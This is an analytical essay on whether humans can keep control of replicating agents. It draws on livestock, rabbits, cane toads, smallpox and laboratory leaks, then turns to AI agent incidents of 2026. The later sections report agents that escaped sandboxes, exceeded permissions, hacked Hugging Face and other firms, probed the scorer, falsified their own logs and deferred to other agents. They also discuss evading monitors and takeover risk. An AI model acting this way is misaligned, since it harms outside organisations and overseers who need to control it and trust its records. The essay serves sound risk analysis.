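| Fatal dog attacks in the United States, 2011 to 2021 | Yes | No | Usually within minutes | 468 deaths |
| Feral camels in Australia, from the 1920s | No, owners released them on purpose | Yes, over the feral herds | Partly | Damage to waterholes, plants and fences |
| Feral goats on Santiago and northern Isabela | No, people mostly released them on purpose | Yes, over the feral herds | By 2006 | Loss of plants that giant tortoises eat |
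| Africanised bees, from 1957 | Yes | Yes | Not yet | More than 400 deaths in Venezuela alone |

### Boudry and Friederich on domesticated AI

The claim that AI resembles livestock began as a reply to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution could make the most influential AI systems selfish. Natural selection requires only variation, differences in how well the variants spread, and traits that pass to the next generation. AI systems meet these conditions, since there are many versions and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expected competition between firms to favour systems that gain influence in ways that harm people.

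In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the conditions but point out that sheepdogs do too, since the conditions can be met whoever does the selecting. In the wild, an animal that puts its own survival first tends to leave more offspring, but on a farm the keeper may kill it for biting. Boudry and Friederich define domestication as control of reproduction, so they count AI as domesticated so far, because people decide which models to build, release and retire. They see no reason to expect selfish systems by default, since customers and regulators want obedient products. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and predicts the opposite fault, systems that flatter their users.

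They add two caveats to the argument. First, domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill. Second, if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, natural selection would take over and the danger would be grave.

The argument is a better reply to Hendrycks than to Omohundro, whose reason for expecting resistance to shutdown doesn't depend on evolution or selfishness. Boudry and Friederich set that reason aside as outside their scope. They also say that a system that designs its own successors would not be under blind selection. That is true, but people wouldn't be doing the selecting either, so the point does little to show that people would stay in control.

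In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a paper warning about AI that can evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they don't. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders chose traits such as the taste of milk, which didn't affect their control of the animals, whereas developers choose AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait most likely to help the systems escape. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any player and no harder to control. But a chess program has nothing to gain from understanding its operator, so the example shows only that ability in one narrow field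 is harmless, which few people dispute.

Müller and colleagues also objected that many people can now copy and modify AI models, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that every lineage turns out the same. This answer does not address lineages that can spread without help, as the bees did. In such cases one person can undo everyone else's care, for example by removing a grid.

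The two sides also disagree about what testing can reveal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that testers will see only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, testers who tried 10,000 tasks would see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. Customers who then gave it ten million tasks would see it fail about 100 times. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that until recently every breeder selected visible traits without understanding the biology behind them. That is historically fair, but a vicious bull is dangerous in only one place at a time, while every copy of a model has the same flaw. A dog also can't work out what its breeder is looking for and behave accordingly. Boudry and Friederich concede that an AI system might, though they think it would have to be somewhat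 selfish already.

Diamond's count is also hard to use because people domesticated the species that were easiest to control and left out the rest. No domesticated species on his list has permanently escaped human control as a whole, so the Jeffreys prior gives a chance of 0.5/15, or about 3%, that the next one will. If the question is instead whether people would fail to bring a new large species under their direction at all, and the 134 others count as failures, the estimate is 134.5/149, or 90%. Neither figure is a good value for p2. People lost little by giving up on zebras because they already had horses, and an undomesticated zebra is no threat to human power. Humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the total weight of mammals on Earth, so people have dominated even the animals they couldn't tame, by being much more capable than them.

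### Which conditions developers can reproduce

Control of copying is the easiest to reproduce with AI. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers decides whether there will be another copy, which gives it more control than most cat owners have over whether their cats have kittens. The developer gives up that control when it publishes the model for download, and could also lose it if the model is stolen. Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, because any imperfect barrier favours the systems best at getting past it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

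Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks somebody will probably release one eventually. He expects a long contest in which obedient AI systems hunt down feral ones, much as the collared goats helped hunters find feral goats in the Galápagos. The hunters succeeded because they had helicopters and the goats didn't understand what the collars were for.

People can limit an AI system's electricity and computing power as they limit an animal's food, and restrict its access as they fence an animal in. These controls work well until the animal or system finds another supply. Feral camels found plenty to eat in Australia, and an escaped program would need only an unguarded computer.

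Developers can select for tameness faster than Belyaev could with his foxes, because they can adjust a model directly instead of waiting a year for cubs. But Belyaev selected only for tameness, while developers also reward persistence and skill. Farmers could also recover from mistakes over thousands of generations because each new calf was about as clever as its mother. Domesticated mammals generally have smaller brains for their size than their wild ancestors, so the keepers' advantage, if anything, grew. A new AI model is usually more capable than the one before, so the good behaviour of earlier models is weaker evidence of how the new one will behave.

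The gap in intelligence between keeper and animal is the hardest condition to preserve with advanced AI. A horse is much stronger than its rider, but a simple latch holds it because it rarely works out how to open one. The NESS (2026) notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Developers could preserve the gap by building narrow systems, such as one that only reads X-rays, but they would forgo much of what customers want from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people using AI to keep pace with AI acting alone. If they are right, the comparison with livestock is fairly encouraging, but otherwise developers would face a situation that no farmer has faced.

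## Adding pathogens and invasive species to the record

Farmers control livestock mainly by deciding which animals breed, but nobody decides this for wild rabbits or influenza viruses. These rabbits and viruses reproduce on their own, and natural selection changes them when people try to kill them. They don't devise strategies for evading human control, so their history is evidence about how hard it is to control something that replicates and adapts, but not about the added difficulty of controlling an opponent that plans.

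### The number and cost of invasive species

An invasive species is one that people have carried outside its natural range, where it has spread and done harm. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. More than 37,000 species now live and breed in places where people took them, and about 200 more turn up each year. Researchers have documented harm from more than 3,500 of them. Invasive species cost more than $423 billion in 2019, about 92% of it from damage and the rest from managing them, and Roy and colleagues think this total is probably a gross underestimate. The documented cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970, though better records probably explain some of the rise.

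Fewer than one in ten of the established species have done any documented harm, so people often lose control of a species without being harmed by it. The harm can also come late. The amethyst gem clam stayed scarce in the western United States for more than fifty years, then multiplied after an invasive crab reduced the numbers of a native clam that competed with it.

### Rabbits in Australia

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria, released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. *The current status and future directions of myxoma virus* gives an estimate of three billion rabbits by 1930. That is about 27 doublings in 70 years, or about one every two and a half years. Rabbits ruined crops and stripped the plants that held the soil in place. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 km long to keep them out, but some had crossed its route before workers finished it in 1907.

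In 1950 government scientists in Australia released the myxoma virus, which causes a mild skin growth in a South American rabbit but kills European rabbits. Mosquitoes spread it across the European rabbits' whole range there within five years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%.

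The original strain killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Within two years, slightly weaker strains had become the most common, although scientists kept releasing the deadly one. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on the skin, so a rabbit that survives longer infects more mosquitoes. Very weak strains also spread less, because the rabbits' immune systems cleared them. The rabbits became more resistant, since the few that survived each outbreak were the ones that bred. When scientists infected young wild rabbits with the same strain after successive outbreaks, fewer and fewer died.

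The virus and the rabbits did not settle into a stable balance. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that strains from the 1990s caused a new form of the disease, in which the immune system collapses, and that some killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. The most likely explanation is that selection favoured strains that could overcome wild rabbits' resistance. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes the same early pattern of weaker viruses and more resistant rabbits in Europe, where the disease spread from a separate release in France.

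By 1995 Australian scientists were testing another virus, a calicivirus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, in pens on Wardang Island in South Australia. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* reconstructs its escape. The virus began spreading between pens on 23 September and probably infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area the next day. It seems to have reached the mainland by 1 October, though nobody confirmed a dead rabbit there until 12 October. By late October it was killing rabbits more than 300 km away, and flies had probably carried it there.

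The island is only about 3 km from the mainland, and the authorities had a plan in case the virus escaped. Effler (2015), in *Australia's War against Rabbits*, reports that the plan failed. The government adopted the virus and began releasing it in 1996. The next year a farmer allegedly smuggled it into New Zealand, where the authorities had refused to allow it, and other farmers helped spread it.

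Australian farmers mostly welcomed the rabbit deaths, and this loss of control achieved what officials had hoped a controlled release would. Officials had no say in the arrival of the next variant, which scientists found in an Australian rabbit in May 2015. Hall, Mahar and colleagues (2015), in *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia*, describe it as partly able to overcome immunity to the older strains. It also infects hares and cottontails and threatens wild rabbits in their native range, according to *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia*.

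### Cane toads

Queensland's sugar researchers brought cane toads to Australia for biological control, the use of one organism to suppress another. In 1935 they imported about 100 toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young to eat the beetles that damage sugar cane. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads might become a pest themselves. The federal government stopped further releases, but allowed them again in 1936 after pressure from Queensland. The toads did little to control the beetles. Australia now probably has more than 200 million cane toads, and they have spread across the north of the country into Western Australia.

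The toads' skin glands contain a poison that kills many of the animals that try to eat them, including large lizards and quolls, which are cat-sized marsupials. The toads have also become faster. The edge of their range advanced by about 10 km a year early on, and later by 50 km a year or more. The toads at the front are the ones that travelled farthest, and they breed with each other, so each generation there inherits a tendency to travel. Biologists found that toads at the front had longer legs than those in areas colonised decades earlier. The toads were not trying to evade control, but a control programme based on their speed in the 1940s would still have been too late.

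People still have one good chance to stop the toads' advance. Toads between the Kimberley and the Pilbara, in Western Australia, survive the dry season only by using water that ranchers supply to cattle. Ecologists propose sealing off those supplies to create a dry strip that the toads can't cross.

### Clearing islands

People have a much better record on islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, collected 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands since 1872. They put the success rate at 88%, or 1,081 of 1,227 completed attempts. This leaves out 167 cases in which the animals came back. If those count as failures, the rate is still 78%. People are also less likely to report failures.

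The contrast between islands and mainlands is clearest with rabbits. Spatz and colleagues record success in 74 of 81 completed attempts (91%) against rabbits and hares, and half of those successes were on islands of about 90 hectares or less. In one of the larger cases, the Australian government cleared rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island, which covers about 130 square kilometres. Its workers first released the calicivirus, then dropped poisoned bait from helicopters and sent hunters with dogs after the survivors. Australia has also used the virus on its mainland, which is nearly 60,000 times as large, but hasn't come close to clearing rabbits there.

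A population that multiplies by λ each year shrinks only if people remove more than 1 − 1/λ of it each year. If rabbits triple in a year when food is plentiful, people have to remove more than two thirds of them every year. At that rate, a disease that kills 90% once sets the population back by only about two years. The size of the area matters because hunters can reach every animal on an island, where new ones rarely arrive, and can kill them all before the survivors replace the losses. On a continent, some animals always survive out of reach.

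### Smallpox and the Birmingham infection

The eradication of smallpox is the main exception. The disease killed as many as 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to the history magazine Origins. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967. The Center for Global Development puts the total cost at about $300 million, and countries where the disease was still present paid two thirds of it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

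Teams could control smallpox without vaccinating everybody. They searched villages for patients, paid guards to keep each one at home until the scabs had fallen off, and vaccinated everyone the patient had met and everyone living within 5 km. These measures removed the virus's potential hosts faster than it could reach them. *Smallpox* reports that 150,000 people were searching villages in the Indian subcontinent at one time. It helped that smallpox infects only humans in nature, that its rash usually made patients easy to identify, and that the virus never evolved resistance to the vaccine.

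Ten months after the Somali case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox virus. *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the campaign, recounts that doctors first took her rash for a drug reaction and suspected smallpox only after thirteen days. Health officials then vaccinated and monitored about 290 people who might have met her. Parker died on 11 September 1978. Her mother was the only other person to catch the disease, and she recovered.

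People still dispute how the virus reached Parker. The official inquiry (Shooter 1980, *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*) concluded that it came from the laboratory, most probably through an air duct. But a court dismissed a prosecution of the university, and the minister wrote in the foreword to the published inquiry that how the infection happened "remained unexplained". Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book by the microbiologist Mark Pallen, reports the rival explanation that Parker had probably gone into one of the laboratory's rooms.

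The inquiry also found that a photographer who worked in the same studio had caught a milder form of smallpox in 1966, at the start of an outbreak of 72 cases, and that nobody had suspected the laboratory in the twelve years since. In London in 1973, a technician caught smallpox after watching colleagues handle the virus on an open bench, and two of the three people infected after her died. Governments did not quickly reduce the number of laboratories holding the virus until after Birmingham, when it fell from 13 to 7 within a year. Two laboratories still hold it. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* notes that scientists rebuilt the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA in 2017, so destroying the last stocks would not rule out the return of smallpox.

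### Laboratory infections with SARS

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 before isolation and quarantine ended the epidemic. Laboratory staff then caught the virus at work six times. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes each case.

In August 2003, a student in Singapore who thought he was handling West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. That December, a researcher in Taiwan who was hurrying to catch a flight cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then travelled before anyone knew he was infected. Neither infected anyone else. The other four infections came from one institute in Beijing in 2004. One of those four patients, a student who hadn't worked with the SARS virus, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse,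 who infected five more people. Officials quarantined at least 747 people, and the outbreak stopped at eleven cases.

SARS patients seldom spread the disease before they were visibly ill, which gave officials time to find their contacts. The related virus that causes COVID-19 often spreads from people without symptoms, and quarantine failed to contain it. Its origin is disputed. A WHO advisory group considers infection from animals the best-supported explanation, but cannot rule out a laboratory accident because it hasn't received all the information it asked for.

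### The influenza strain of 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957, when another type replaced it, and returned in northeastern China in May 1977. It soon spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, but this one was nearly the same as strains from about 1950. *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* says that scientists now generally assume an unidentified laboratory had kept it frozen.

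The evidence for human involvement is strong, but it doesn't establish what people did. Some of the 1977 viruses grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that researchers select for when making live vaccines. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a 1976 WHO meeting urged extreme caution with live H1N1 vaccines because they knew some researchers planned to test them. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* therefore concludes that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial was the most likely source.

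Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza* calls the origin "in fact unknown", partly because one of the virus's genes resembles that of a 1947 strain, and such mixtures can form naturally. It also argues that a laboratory responsible for the release would have admitted it by now. This is much less convincing, because the Soviet government concealed the cause of a 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for thirteen years. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that nobody has confirmed the frozen-sample theory.

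Whoever started it, nobody stopped it. The returned strain circulated until 2009, when a new H1N1 strain replaced it.

### Antibiotic resistance

Pathogens also adapt to the drugs people use against them. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species. In a 2016 experiment at Harvard, Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues let bacteria spread across a large plate containing bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. The bacteria stopped at each band until a resistant mutant appeared and its descendants spread into the band. In less than two weeks, they were growing in about 1,000 times the dose that would have killed their ancestors.

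Bacteria that resist one drug remain resistant when doctors switch to another, so it matters whether doctors give drugs one after another or together. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists drug A by chance, and one in 100 million resists drug B. A patient with a billion bacteria has about ten that resist A. If doctors give A alone, those ten multiply into a new population, and giving B later can fail in the same way. If they give both drugs together, the chance that any bacterium resists both is about one in ten million. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason.

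Institutions have regained some control over resistant bacteria. Bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant form of a common bacterium, fell by more than 80% in England between 2004 and 2012, after hospitals improved hygiene and began screening patients. But the Global Burden of Disease project estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021. People no longer fully control whether antibiotics work, though they still decide which ones to make and sell.

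### The scores

For these cases the operator is whoever held, released or used the agent. A natural disease has none.

| Event | Did the operator lose control? | Did institutions lose control? | Did anyone regain it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits in Australia, from 1859 | No, settlers released them on purpose | Yes | Partly, with viruses; on many islands, fully | Ruined crops, erosion, loss of native wildlife |
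| Myxoma virus in Australia, from 1950 | No, scientists released it on purpose | Yes, over how it evolved | Not yet | Little to people; killing rabbits was the aim |
| Rabbit calicivirus, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Little in Australia, where officials soon adopted it |
| Cane toads, from 1935 | No, researchers released them on purpose | Yes | Not on the mainland | Sharp declines in native predators |
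| Smallpox before eradication | No operator | Yes, wherever it was spreading | By 1977 | As many as 300 million deaths in the twentieth century |
| Birmingham smallpox infection, 1978 | Yes | Briefly | Within weeks | Two cases, one of them fatal |
| SARS laboratory infections, 2003 and 2004 | Yes | Briefly, in Beijing | Within weeks | 13 cases, one of them fatal |
| H1N1 influenza, 1977 | Probably, but the origin is disputed | Yes | No, another strain replaced it in 2009 | Mild for most; estimates of deaths vary widely |
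| Antibiotic resistance | Yes, when a drug stops working | Partly | Partly, in some hospitals | More than a million deaths a year |

People kept or regained control when the agent was confined or had reached only a few hosts, but rarely once it was reproducing faster than they could remove it. Rabbits, the myxoma virus, the calicivirus, cane toads and the 1977 influenza all spread across a continent or further, and people have recalled none of them. With no successes in five cases, the Jeffreys prior gives a chance of 0.5/6, or 8%, of recalling the next one. Officials stopped five laboratory outbreaks early: Birmingham, the London infections of 1973 and the SARS infections in three cities. For these, the same prior gives a chance of 5.5/6, or 92%, of stopping the next one.

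The gap is partly an effect of hindsight, because an escape belongs in the first group only if nobody stopped it in time. Famous cases are also a poor sample. Dhawan and colleagues found reports of 70 laboratory leaks since 1901, of which 56 caused cases in the community, but few people write up a leak that infects nobody. The pattern is still believable because it has a clear mechanism and the island record is large.

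Smallpox shows that an agent can be common and still be eliminated. The screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle, is another example. The US government began releasing huge numbers of sterilised males in the 1950s, and females that mate with them have no offspring. Suppose a million fertile males share an area with nine million sterile ones, and the population would otherwise grow fivefold each generation. Only one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 500,000 fertile males. If the releases continue at the same rate, the following generations have about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, and then none. This method gets more effective as the flies become scarce, whereas hunting gets harder. By 2006 the releases had cleared the fly from North and Central America as far south as Panama, where continuing releases kept it out. The fly broke through in 2023 and had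 reached southern Mexico by late 2024.

Preventing invasions is much cheaper than controlling species that have already established themselves. Between 1959 and 2006, biologists found a new alien species in North America's Great Lakes about every seven months. Canada and the United States then required ships to manage the ballast water they carry for stability, and Roy and colleagues report that the number of newly established species fell by 85%.

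### What organisms can't show about AI

Organisms are a pessimistic comparison for AI in some ways. Nobody designed rabbits to be easy to recall, whereas a developer could make an AI system stop when it loses contact with its owner, just as Stuxnet had an end date. If somebody did release a self-replicating AI agent, as Boudry expects, the spread of rabbits suggests it would be best to act while the copies are few and all in known places.

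People can also examine software more closely than organisms. An engineer can copy a program, pause it and read its instructions, whereas scientists had to infect rabbits with a new strain of myxoma virus to find out how deadly it was. Modern AI models fall in between, because developers can copy and test them at will but can't reliably predict their behavior from the numbers inside them.

In another way the comparison is too optimistic, because no organism in the table had a model of the people opposing it. Bacteria die when two drugs are given together because they can't wait until the doctor stops one of them. Cane toads don't know about the plan for a dry strip, so they can't prepare by hiding on the far side. An AI system that understood its opponents might wait, or behave well while they were watching. The record of rabbits and viruses is evidence about what happens when replication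 is faster than removal, but it contains no test of defences against that kind of deception.

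## Adding the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 to the record

AI agents can sometimes find out that people are trying to stop them, unlike rabbits and viruses. In 2026, agents belonging to several companies got into other organisations' systems without permission, and some also tried to deceive the program scoring them. These cases are the closest in the record to the goal-directed systems that people worry about, so they are the best evidence so far about p2, the chance of permanently losing control of such a system.

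### How long agents work alone

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their independence by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later found that its method had overstated recent figures by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

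A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and those tasks have clearer instructions and easier scoring than most jobs. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can stand in for an employee for two days. In September 2026 Help Net Security reported, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

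Current agents are therefore somewhere between a tool and an independent agent. People choose the task and often correct the work, but the agent chooses the steps and looks for another way when one fails, and the trouble in 2026 came from those steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in finding and using weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

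METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of these agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without Hugging Face. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check whether they had got the answers in the approved way, but the attack didn't improve their scores.

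Hugging Face's staff also concluded that the agents did not intend to cause damage. One of its investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

These agents easily meet the definition of a goal-directed system. They divided up the work and tried other approaches when one failed. Some researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in falsifying small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked. But their goal was to pass a test, and there is little sign that they cared about staying in operation. The attack wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. This is only weak evidence against Omohundro's argument, since agents that didn't expect their runs to end had no reason to resist.

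Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Others had doubts but dropped them when another agent told them to go ahead, as if that agent had the authority to give permission.

### How people noticed, and how long it took

OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages where other agents could read them. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how much this mattered. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By the evening of 8 July newly launched agents had set up another message board. The agents had also entered other companies' systems, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes.

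Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers and nearly eight weeks after an agent had first reached the internet. By then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

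OpenAI then quarantined the main model involved, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. In November it gave four outside groups, including METR, access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material.

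The evidence about July has the same limits. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from its findings, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it notes otherwise. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Incidents at other companies

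On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, the week after OpenAI made a similar announcement (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches happened during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. Malicious software that one model published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes further unauthorised actions by agents running on both companies' models, again during security tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found that its systems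 hacked into places they shouldn't have.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, after it had tightened its security, when a model in training got out of its closed environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. California's attorney general says that the run continued for two more hours before reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Both accounts can be true, because a reviewer who notices a problem still has to decide to stop it. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.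 If this alert was among the most severe, OpenAI missed its own target.

OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

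| Event | Did the operator lose control? | Did institutions lose control? | Did anyone regain it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Hugging Face did, over some servers; OpenAI could have ended the runs but didn't know about the attack | Hugging Face contained it by 16 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Exposed credentials and some private data |
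| Anthropic's models at three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Yes | Probably the three organisations did, over the systems entered | Yes, as far as anyone has reported | Unauthorised access; malicious software on 15 systems |
| OpenAI's model in training, 20 September 2026 | Yes | No | After about two hours, by California's account | None known |

OpenAI's score for July is the debatable one. It could have shut down every agent at any time, so by the institutional test it never lost control. But its staff can't stop an attack they don't know about, whereas Knight Capital's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong. Under the European definition, July was a loss of control because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its models.

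### How many times control lapsed

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. The cases include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. No court has tested the allegations, and an OpenAI spokesman told NPR that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

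As far as is known, people regained control in all of them. The Jeffreys prior then gives a chance that the next lapse will be permanent, which depends on the count, as it did for accidents with nuclear weapons. The chance is 0.5/28, or 1.8%, with the 27 public incidents, and 0.5/81, or 0.6%, with 80. If 20,000 of the security incidents were real lapses, it is about 0.0025%. With the count of 80, the same prior gives about a 29% chance that at least one of the next 80 lapses will be permanent, though much of that is due to the prior's pessimistic starting assumption.

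Even the middle figure is hard to apply to advanced AI. Many of the incidents probably came from the same few weaknesses in the same company's test systems, so they count as far fewer than 80 independent trials. The next agents will also be more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

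People can also count incidents that AI didn't cause. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's guess that superintelligence was to blame. The companies and officials traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

### Whether testing filters out systems that misbehave

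Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can control AI partly because, they argue, a system will have to work reliably in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make important decisions. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so a system that takes instructions too literally would never get far enough to cause a catastrophe.

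The 2026 incidents at first seem a good example of this. The misbehaviour appeared in tests, and the model behind the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face found that the intruders had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. OpenAI quarantined the model and later shelved another for a similar fault, at considerable cost. Its released products also had protections that the July tests lacked. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the rate at which the models compromised its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

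California's lawyers also treat the attack as ordinary negligence. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, they call it "entirely foreseeable" because they say OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. This resembles Bhopal, where the factory had the necessary safeguards but managers had let them lapse. If the attorney general is right, a court can make OpenAI pay for its carelessness, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to end a race to neglect safety.

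The other reading disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that a system has only the power that people grant it. Nobody granted these agents access to Hugging Face. They took it during a test that was supposed to establish whether the model was safe to use, and the intrusion affected a real company even though it happened during a test.

The filter was also slow. OpenAI saw the first signs in May, then resumed testing in July after fixing only part of the problem. Meanwhile, the agents were studying the filter, though they misunderstood how the scorer worked. A system that tries to learn what its examiners check, and can falsify some of its own records, may one day pass a test it should fail, and Boudry and Friederich's sheepdogs never had that ability. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and adds, as a personal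 view, that it might be the last one people get.

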